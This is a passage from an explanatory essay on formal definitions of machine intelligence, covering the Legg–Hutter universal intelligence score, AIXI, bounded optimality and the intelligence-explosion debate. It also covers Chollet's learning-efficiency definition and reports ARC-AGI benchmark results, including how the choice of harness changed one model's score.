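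An agent's value in an environment, *V*, is the average total reward it earns there. With fair coins and these rewards, an agent that guesses at random has a value of 1/3. An agent that always guesses one head has a value of 0.5, which is the best possible in this environment but only half the highest value the definition allows.

### Weighting environments by their simplicity

The score covers every environment that a computer program could describe, including those with random elements such as coin tosses. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*²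 − 98*k* + 48 also produces these four numbers and continues with 58.

The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will print them. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with complexity *K* has a weight of 2^(−*K*). The score of an agent π is the sum of its weighted values over all environments μ:

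Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π,μ)

Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions 1, 2 and 3 bits long. A specialist earns the maximum reward in the first and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns half the maximum in each.

| Environment | Length | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
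| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.5** | **0.4375** |

The specialist wins because its one skill suits the simplest environment. If A took 3 bits and C took 1 instead, the specialist's score would fall to 0.125, while the generalist's would stay at 0.4375.

Real specialists usually score low, because the tasks they are good at take many bits to describe. If the shortest program for chess were 500 bits long, chess would have a weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do almost nothing else, so *Universal Intelligence* gives it a very low score. A simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, would score higher.

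Agents that use more information score higher still. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one, so it has to remember its last action. In another, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting for two rounds, but only an agent that looks two steps ahead can discover this by planning. This ranking fits the integration definition well, though the score measures only results.

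Because the score averages over many environments, it also gives little credit for luck. Suppose someone offers you twenty banknotes one at a time, and you get each of the first twelve by saying yes. A sensible person says yes to the thirteenth. If that yes would get you shot, a person who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive by saying no. But saying yes is better in most of the simple environments that start with the same twelve rounds.

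Dominitz and Manski welcome the link between intelligence and good decisions but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. If two explanations fit the data equally well, we cannot use the data to choose between them, so a preference for the simpler one needs another justification. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no method does better than any other on average if every possible problem counts equally, so some preference is unavoidable, but whether it should be for simplicity remains an open question.

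### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program for chess could be one word long. Legg and Hutter therefore measure every program's length on one *reference machine*, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program.

Switching to a different machine changes every environment's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, because each machine can run the other's programs through an interpreter. If the interpreter in each direction is at most 10 bits long, that limit is 10 bits. But a 10-bit change alters an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and a 2-bit change was enough to reverse the ranking of the specialist and the generalist.

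Legg and Hutter (2006) concede in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that changing the reference machine can change which agent ranks higher. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple, but possibly large for agents simpler than the machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. One can choose a machine on which the shortest program describes an environment that gives full reward forever if the agent's first action is "left", and no reward otherwise. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent that starts with "left" scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. More generally, for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that puts its score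 as close to the maximum as you like.

These machines are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by asking how easily different machines can imitate one another, and proved that this method does not identify one. An evaluator could instead require a short interpreter between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but would then have to choose the standard machine.

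The evaluator also cannot avoid choosing a reference machine by relying only on comparisons that hold under any weights. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival. One agent can still do better than another on every task in a small set. The Legg–Hutter score therefore puts all minds on one scale only after someone has chosen the reference machine, and each machine gives a different scale with its own maximum.

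### How AIXI learns and plans

The agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score is AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds it from decision theory and a theory of prediction by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, weighted by its simplicity. In each round, it does three things:

1. It updates the weights, so that hypotheses lose weight when they predicted the latest observation badly and drop out when they ruled it out.
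2. It considers every possible plan and calculates the total reward that each would bring on average across the remaining hypotheses.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan.

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons in each round. The left button always pays 60 cents. There are two hypotheses about the right button. The simpler one is that it never pays. The other, which takes one more bit to describe, is that it always pays a dollar. The extra bit gives the second hypothesis half the weight of the first, so the chance that the right button pays is 1/3.

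| Rounds left | Always press left | Try right first, then use the better button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | $0.33 |
| 3 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| 4 | $2.40 | $2.53 |
| 10 | $6.00 | $6.93 |

AIXI presses the left button when one round remains, but tries the right button when four or more remain, because it then has enough time to benefit if that button gives a reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores without a separate exploration rule or a bonus for novelty. It stops exploring once the information is no longer worth the reward it would give up to get it.

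Solomonoff's theory also limits how many mistakes a predictor needs to make. Suppose a 100-bit program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and a predictor always chooses the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake rules out hypotheses that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the correct hypothesis's weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the predictor can make at most 100 mistakes, no matter how long the sequence is.

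AIXI has the maximum Legg–Hutter score by construction, because it chooses its actions to maximise the same weighted average of rewards over environments that defines the score. It is in effect an ideal observer for all computable problems, like the observer whose weighting of sight and touch gave the best possible estimate of a ridge's height.

Even AIXI cannot earn the maximum reward in every environment. If one environment rewards only agents that start by going left and another rewards only those that start by going right, no agent can succeed in both. AIXI chooses the direction whose reward has more weight, so other agents can outperform it in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, which nobody would want AIXI to drive because it would have to learn what a road is, whereas an ordinary self-driving system starts with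 a great deal of knowledge about roads.

Genewein and colleagues answer that a fair comparison would either set AIXI against the method for training an AI model, not the trained model, or give AIXI the same training data as the model. A specialised system may still outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI must eventually do better as the range of tests grows.

The limit on prediction mistakes doesn't extend to actions, because an agent sees only the results of what it actually does. Leike and Hutter construct versions of AIXI that do very badly for this reason. They choose a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment in which departing from an arbitrary routine brings zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the routine, this environment behaves exactly like an ordinary one, so no observation is evidence against it. AIXI therefore keeps to the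 routine unless the routine's expected reward is close to zero.

For example, if the routine predicts coin tosses and gets only one in three right, AIXI would follow it and do worse than random guessing. Such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary reference machine. The rigged machine can still resemble an ordinary one in some respects. If AIXI follows the routine whenever it expects a reward of at least 0.001, the rigged machine can run every ordinary program with only 10 extra bits.

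### Why nobody can build AIXI

No computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suppose a researcher has found a 60-bit program that describes an environment. To show that it is the shortest, she has to rule out up to about 10¹⁸ shorter ones. Some of these will still be running after a year, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. She knows the complexity is at most 60 bits, but she may never find out whether it is lower.

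AIXI uses these complexities to weight its hypotheses, so no computer can run it. Even if one could, considering every possible future would take far too long. Calculating an agent's exact score has the same problem. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time. In one such measure, a 10-bit program that runs for a billion steps counts as about 40 bits, because each doubling of the running time adds one bit.

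*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a prototype test that scores agents on randomly generated programs. Each score is an estimate from a finite sample of programs, and it still depends on the choice of reference machine.

Hutter also designed AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. In each round, it runs every program of up to *l* bits for up to *t* steps. It then follows the program with the highest estimate of future reward, counting only programs that provably do not overestimate it. Hutter shows that AIXI*tl* is at least as intelligent, in a formal sense, as any agent within the same limits on length and time. But each round takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. For programs of up to one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, that is about 10²⁴⁰⁸ times the limit of *t* steps.

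Given unlimited memory, computable agents can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as you like. Leike and Hutter prove this for a version of the score that gives later rewards less and less weight. An agent that has memorised AIXI's response to every possible history of the first *k* rounds can lose only later rewards, which hardly count if *k* is large enough. The proof doesn't help anyone build such an agent, because no general method can work out what AIXI would do, and the table of responses would soon be too large for any real memory.

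Practical approximations of AIXI are much weaker. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built one that learned tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man from rewards alone. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in the score.

### The best program for a given machine

AIXI's score is a maximum for an agent with unlimited computing time. In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a maximum that suits real machines better. They called an agent "bounded optimal" if no other program that its machine could run, given the machine's speed and memory, would do better in the environments the agent will face.

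Suppose a sorting machine has one second to read the address on each letter. It can use one of three programs.

| Program | Time per letter | Addresses read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 seconds | 90% |
| Careful | 0.8 seconds | 97% |
| Exhaustive | 5 seconds | 99% |

The exhaustive program misses every deadline, so the careful one is best. On a machine half as fast, the careful program would take 1.6 seconds and also miss the deadline, so the quick program would be best. On a machine ten times as fast, the exhaustive program would finish in half a second. If the remaining 1% of addresses are illegible, an even faster machine would not improve the results further.

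Unlike AIXI, a bounded-optimal agent can exist on a real computer. A machine with one kilobyte of memory for its program can hold at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different programs, and at least one of them must have the highest average score. Nobody could find it by testing them all, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets this standard if it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine.

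Some psychologists use bounded optimality to explain human errors. A mental shortcut that looks foolish may be a good use of a slow brain with little time. But even if people made the best possible use of their brains, a larger or faster machine could still do much better. The limit set by bounded optimality rises with the machine's resources until it reaches the best possible performance on the task.

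Russell's definition also makes clear that a program's performance depends on the machine that runs it. Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that theories of AI too often ignore this. He compares the separation of software from hardware to René Descartes's separation of mind from body, and says that separating them makes the claim that AIXI is the upper bound subjective.

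Bennett proposes a different bound. He describes an agent as part of its environment and limits it to a finite set of facts its body or hardware can represent. The ideal learner chooses the least specific rule that fits its examples. Suppose a new shop assistant sees a colleague refund a red shirt on Monday and a blue shirt on Tuesday, both with receipts. "Refund anything with a receipt" is less specific than "refund shirts with receipts on Mondays and Tuesdays", so the ideal learner chooses the first rule. Bennett proves that no other way of choosing rules learns more efficiently from examples.

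Bennett's proof assumes that every task the agent could represent is equally likely. This removes the need for a reference machine, but the result still depends on which facts the agent can represent and on weighting all tasks equally, though real tasks are not equally common. His bound is therefore objective only if we accept these assumptions. He concludes that AGI will be safer but more limited than earlier theories suggested.

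### Speed and the quality of decisions

The sorting machine made better decisions when it got faster, but greater speed does not always improve decisions. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) examines the difference because many people expect an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. One argument for it starts with computers that double in speed after every two years of research. If AI systems running on those computers did the research, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

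Physical limits would eventually stop this process. Hutter also asks whether it would be an explosion of intelligence or only of speed, which depends on what gets faster.

| What speeds up | Effect on the agent's decisions |
|---|---|
| The agent and its environment equally | None, apart from their speed |
| Only the agent | More thought about each observation, but less new information for each hour of thought |
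| Only the environment | More information for each decision, but less thought about it |

If a computer running a simulated society becomes a thousand times faster, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together. The inhabitants notice nothing unless they can see the outside world, which seems to slow down. People outside could record the simulation and play it back in slow motion. If the inhabitants surpass humans only in speed, the recording would look like ordinary life.

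Speeding up only the agent is more useful. A chess program that has ten times as long to think usually finds better moves. But Hutter suspects that a fixed amount of information limits what an agent can do, as it limited Aaronson's simulated Einstein while he waited for experiments. Many AI methods also stop improving before they reach the best possible decision, even with more computing time.

Speed is hard to separate completely from intelligence. If two programs always make the same choices and one is faster, many people would hesitate to call the faster one more intelligent. But under a deadline, the slower program may have to act before it has finished, and so choose differently.

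### AIXI as the end of a continuum

Genewein and colleagues describe ASI in terms of both speed and quality. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better than such a group on virtually any task, in a tenth of the time or less. They exclude later technology because the experts might otherwise build an ASI and ask it for the answer.

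AIXI is the theoretical agent at the end of their continuum. It would learn more from the same data than any ASI, and ever more powerful ASIs could approach it without reaching it. A system that matched human experts at everything but did not exceed them would fall between AGI and ASI. The researchers do not calculate a Legg–Hutter score for any of these systems, and say that their use of the score "is not literal". The score gives them a reason to treat intelligence as continuous and to place its theoretical end far beyond ASI, but it does not let them measure how far along the continuum a system is.

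They admit several shortcomings in the theory:

- No computer can calculate AIXI's choices or the score, and the theory has contributed little to recent progress in AI.
- AIXI considers only computable environments. Since AIXI itself is not computable, its hypotheses cannot include a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. A 2025 extension of the theory by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues tries to solve this problem.
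- An average over all computable environments may have little to do with being useful in our world. An evaluator could include only tasks that interest people, but this requires a further choice and could invalidate the proofs about AIXI.
- The choice of reference machine may matter in practice, even though researchers often treat it as unimportant in the limit.

Genewein and colleagues still see a connection between AIXI and today's language models. To predict text from the internet, a model has to learn patterns that let it describe the text more briefly, which roughly resembles searching for short programs. Planning methods added to such a model could play the role of AIXI's second step. Genewein and colleagues take this as some reason to think that present methods could go a long way towards ASI, but they say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

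They also list limits that apply to any ASI, whatever its design. These include the speed of light, the time experiments take, the finite precision of measurements, and the fact that some mathematical problems have no general solution. These limits are real, but few of them show what an ASI could do in a particular case.

### How far people are from the maximum

Hutter uses two imaginary worlds to test whether a maximum level of intelligence would make an intelligence explosion impossible. In the first, the only thing to do is play tic-tac-toe. A perfect strategy is easy to find, and no amount of speed or intelligence can improve on it, so there can be no explosion.

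The second world contains only chess. A perfect strategy exists there too, since a player could in theory follow every line of play to the end of the game. But the calculation is far too large for any computer we could build now, so players can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, *I*, rises steadily from 0 towards the perfect score of 1. The rise looks undramatic, but it would look like an explosion if we plotted it as 1/(1 − *I*) instead.

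| *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

The second number grows without limit as *I* approaches 1, like the rescaled scores on the driving theory test. Hutter prefers the first scale for chess because a program that scores 0.001 higher seems only slightly more intelligent.

In other cases, the second scale makes more sense. If *I* is the share of flights that a pilot lands safely, 1/(1 − *I*) is the average number of flights per accident. An increase from 0.99 to 0.999 is less than one percentage point, but it means one accident in 1,000 flights instead of one in 100. Whether the last steps towards a maximum are small therefore depends on what the score represents and on the consequences of failure.

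Competition can also make a small difference decisive. Hutter compares it to a race in which the winner takes everything after finishing a fraction of a second ahead. Among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in the Legg–Hutter score might determine which survives. But where agents do not compete and mistakes do little harm, the same lead might have no noticeable effect.

The weights in the Legg–Hutter score make small differences even harder to interpret. Suppose two agents are identical except that one plays perfect chess and the other always loses. If chess takes 500 bits to describe, their scores differ by no more than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. The same applies to any other single task with such a long description, so two agents with almost equal scores may differ greatly at work that people care about.

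Nobody knows how close people are to AIXI's score. *Universal Intelligence* says people would probably do well in extremely simple environments, but makes no estimate for complex ones. Much of the human brain is adapted to information from human senses, which would help little with an abstract stream of symbols. The paper suggests that some machine-learning programs might not score much lower than people.

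Hutter considers whether people are already close to the maximum. Behaviour that looked irrational has often made sense once researchers understood the person's goals. If this were generally true, an AI with enormous computing power and similar access to information would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them. Hutter doubts this but says he cannot rule it out. The argument is weak because we can make almost any behaviour look sensible by choosing the goal afterwards.

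He expects much more room because people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, not just faster, and nothing suggests that this series ends with humans. That seems right, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped just below a mathematical maximum when nothing was driving it there. But we cannot infer from this how much room there is. We cannot infer it from the existence of AIXI either, because the proof that AIXI has the highest score would be the same whether people scored 1% or 99% of the maximum.

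## Learning efficiency and the ARC tests

François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently someone or something learns new skills, and he thinks people are already close to the maximum. He designed the ARC tests, a series of puzzles, to measure this efficiency in people and machines. The best AI systems scored below 1% on the newest test in March 2026 and above 60% in September, so there is now some evidence to check his view against.

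### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet started from a more radical position, arguing in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that general intelligence does not exist. In his summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thought that the environment, not the brain, now holds people back, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. He considered humans specialised in being human, as octopuses are in being octopuses, and doubted that a newborn human brain would survive for long in an octopus's body.

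He cited the no-free-lunch theorem to show that no intelligence is fully general. According to the theorem, all methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. The mathematician David Wolpert and the computer scientist William Macready proved it in 1997 for search methods that never check the same option twice.

A similar result for prediction is easy to prove. Suppose someone sees two coin tosses and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three tosses. Each start, such as heads-heads, occurs in two of them, one ending in heads and one in tails. Any prediction after a given start is right in one sequence and wrong in the other, so every rule, whether "expect the same as last time" or "expect the opposite", is right in exactly four of the eight. The same reasoning works for sequences of any length.

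Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted the theorem but denied that it matters in a world with patterns. One of his examples is a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

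(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for instance, the chance of another head is 5/6. The rule assumes nothing about which way a coin is biased, so it can learn any bias from the tosses. But it only counts heads and tails, so it misses patterns in their order. The table compares its long-run share of correct bets with those of two other predictors, each of which always bets on the side it calculates is more likely.

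| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads-tails-tails, repeated | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes 73% heads | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| A careful person who also looks for patterns | 73% | 93% | 100% | 50% |

Each predictor in the table is more general than the one above it, and the more general ones are almost as accurate on the coins that suit the less general ones. All three would be right half the time if averaged over every possible sequence, because for every sequence in which a pattern continues there is another in which it breaks. But anyone who considered all sequences equally likely would still give tails a probability of 50% after seeing a thousand heads in a row.

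Aaronson, whom MIRI quotes, called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky also replied that the part of the human brain that controls movement may well be too specialised to control an octopus's eight arms directly, but that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they have learned to fly aircraft. He noted that people can walk on the Moon although none of their ancestors lived there.

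The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet on his blog that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, but disagreed about what this implies for progress. He argued that a computer simulating many average people at high speed would accelerate science, and that science already accelerates because scientists use its results to build better tools. This objection would hold even if Chollet were right that general intelligence does not exist.

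The theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything, and even AIXI is not such a learner. But it allows learners that are far more general than people.

### LeCun against Hassabis

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* quotes him as saying, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He had made the same point at a Paris conference that February. In a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls human intelligence "quite specialized" and says this is why Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence".

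Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to a report carried by Webull, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that every real system is specialised to some degree, but argued that the human brain could in theory learn any computable task with enough time, memory and data. He noted that a species that evolved to hunt and gather invented chess and modern science.

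A count supports LeCun. A picture of 20 × 20 black or white squares can take about 10¹²⁰ forms, so there are 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ ways to sort such pictures into two groups. A brain that stored 10¹⁶ bits could hold at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ of these rules, a vanishingly small share of the total. But every computer is also limited to a vanishingly small share, and nearly all of the rules have no pattern that anyone would want to learn.

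Problems that have a simple rule but that people still find hard are better evidence. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) gives two examples. People easily find a short route through a set of points but are much worse at finding the longest one, and they struggle with problems in four dimensions. For a computer, a fourth dimension is one more number for each point. A paper that LeCun later co-wrote argues that evolution made human intelligence highly specialised and that people cannot see their own blind spots, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*.

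Hassabis's claim is true but weak, because a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also carry out any computable task. People differ from the laptop in how quickly they learn something new and how few examples they need. LeCun and Hassabis could agree on all this and still disagree about whether to call human intelligence "general".

### Skill relative to prior knowledge and experience

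Chollet made this kind of efficiency the core of his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wanted a measure that would allow comparisons between two AI systems and between AI systems and people. For a single task, and leaving out some details, his formula is

score = skill × difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had before training, and experience is how much relevant new information it received during training. The difficulty of generalisation is the share of the solution that the training examples do not reveal. The full formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training.

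Suppose four people learn a new card game and end up playing it equally well. The units in the table are arbitrary.

| Player | Skill | Difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana picks it up in one evening | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Ben needs seven evenings | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Carla already knew a similar game and needs two | 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1.0 |
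| Dan needs one, but his test uses hands almost identical to those he practised | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

A test of skill alone would give all four the same mark. *Chollet general intelligence test* points out that when two systems perform equally well on the same task, Chollet's formula gives a higher rank to the one that started with less knowledge.

The formula matters most for machines, because a developer can make a program excellent at almost any fixed task by giving it enough examples or hand-written rules, even if it can do nothing else. People can also train a narrow skill on a smaller scale, as the students who practised repeating digits did. *LLMs won't lead to AGI* quotes posts in which Chollet describes intelligence as the ability to improvise in situations for which neither evolution nor past experience has prepared you.

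Like the Legg–Hutter score, this one depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. It also depends on a choice of tasks and weights. Chollet recommends tasks that people can do, which makes the scale useful for comparing systems with people but less suitable for minds that are good at different things.

### The claim that the ball is nearly round

In a later post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet rejects the idea that future AI could have an IQ of 10,000. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, the rate at which a system turns experience into knowledge that it can apply elsewhere. He compares improving this ratio to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since further work hardly changes a ball that is already nearly round. He thinks human intelligence is already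 quite close to the bound. He expects machines to have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but he does not count these as part of the ratio, and he thinks people can get most of their benefit from external tools.

A bound of this kind exists for any fixed class of tasks. Suppose a friend secretly picks one of 1,024 rules at random. You show her examples, and she tells you only whether each one fits. At best, every answer halves the number of rules that remain, so even a perfect learner needs ten examples on average. A learner who needs 12 is 83% as efficient as the perfect learner and could need only two fewer, while one who needs 200 is 5% as efficient and could become 20 times as efficient.

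Chollet is right that gains must become small close to the bound, but the bound's existence doesn't show that people are close to it. To find out, we have to compare people with an ideal learner, and the results depend on the task. People combine sight and touch almost perfectly, but they do no better than chance on problems with five interacting variables.

Towell accepts that people learn nearly as much as possible from each example but denies that this makes them nearly optimal in general. He argues that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that people are weak at any task our ancestors did not evolve to do. Chollet made the same mistake in the other direction in 2017. The theorem guarantees only that people do badly on some conceivable problems, all of which may be patternless and never arise.

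Towell's example of AlphaFold is more persuasive. This Google DeepMind program predicts the shape of a protein, which depends on how hundreds or thousands of parts affect one another at once. Towell says a scientist can write down 500 variables in a notebook but still has to think about them a few at a time, so the notebook stores the information without combining it. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold learned from a huge collection of known proteins, so it is highly skilled but not an efficient learner. That answer defends the claim about the ratio, but the ratio leaves out the ability to consider many interacting variables together, which is central to intelligence under the integration definition. If a computer does this for the scientist, much of the integration takes place in the computer.

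The same applies to speed. Two students who learn equally much from every page have the same conversion ratio, but if one studies for a year and the other for a thousand years, the second will know and be able to do far more. Even if people were within 5% of the best possible ratio, a machine could outperform them by reading more and forgetting less. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It's online material for a book that warns about superintelligence, agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not one simple quantity, but adds that there are still levels AI has not reached.

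### How the ARC puzzles work

Chollet introduced the first ARC test together with his 2019 definition. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called it a kind of IQ test for machines, designed so that memorised answers would not help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

In one of the public puzzles, the first grid contains green lines on a black background. Some lines form closed loops, and others have gaps. In the second grid, the space inside every closed loop is yellow, and everything else is unchanged. Most people see the rule within seconds. The solver then has to apply it to a new grid and colour every square correctly. With ten colours, a grid of 10 × 10 squares has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers, so a random guess will almost certainly be wrong.

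The puzzle requires no language or schooling, only some basic ideas, such as that a line can enclose a space. The designers try to rely only on basic knowledge like this, about objects, counting and simple geometry, so that everyone starts with roughly the same prior knowledge. Each puzzle also has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits how much experience anyone has with it. If both conditions hold, differences in skill should mostly reflect differences in learning efficiency.

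There are now three versions of the ARC tests. The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, describes the first two as measures of passive fluid intelligence, because the solver receives all the information at the start. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the grids of ARC-AGI-1 but combines several rules in one puzzle. For example, the colour of a border may determine how to turn the shape inside it.

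ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels that build on one another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without any preparation.

The scoring compares the number of actions that a player takes with a human baseline, and squares the result:

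score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns no bonus, and later levels carry more weight. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

Quite different performances can therefore produce the same total score. A model would score about 63% if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on levels with 63% of the weight and failed all the others.

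### Human and machine scores

People do well on the tests but not perfectly. In 2024, Solim LeGris and colleagues gave the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to more than 1,700 people, who solved 76% of the easier set and 64% of the harder one on average. On ARC-AGI-2, the average participant in ARC Prize's own trials solved about 60%, although each puzzle was solved by at least two people. A "human baseline" of 100% therefore describes the combined results of a group rather than a typical person's score.

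Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 at first. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December of that year, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

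According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the main advance of 2025 was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback and improves the solution step by step. Some networks with only 7 million parameters achieved competitive results without training on general text. By Chollet's formula, such a network earns credit for using little experience. But it can do almost nothing except ARC puzzles, so the test can reward efficiency within a very narrow range.

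Progress on ARC-AGI-3 took months instead of years. The first score in the table comes from The Decoder, the next three from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the fifth from The Decoder's report on Opus 5, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 with the official setup |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (at the test's launch) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
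| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The squared formula makes the early scores look especially low, because a model that solved every level with ten times as many actions as the baseline would score only 1%. The formula doesn't explain the whole rise, however, since Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before.

### What a harness changes

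On the day of its release in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on the model's choices and determines what it can remember.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations, so it does not have to work everything out again.

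| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scores almost the same however much it reasons. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beats Astra with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 percentage points. With reasoning switched off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably comes from better memory of the game itself. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

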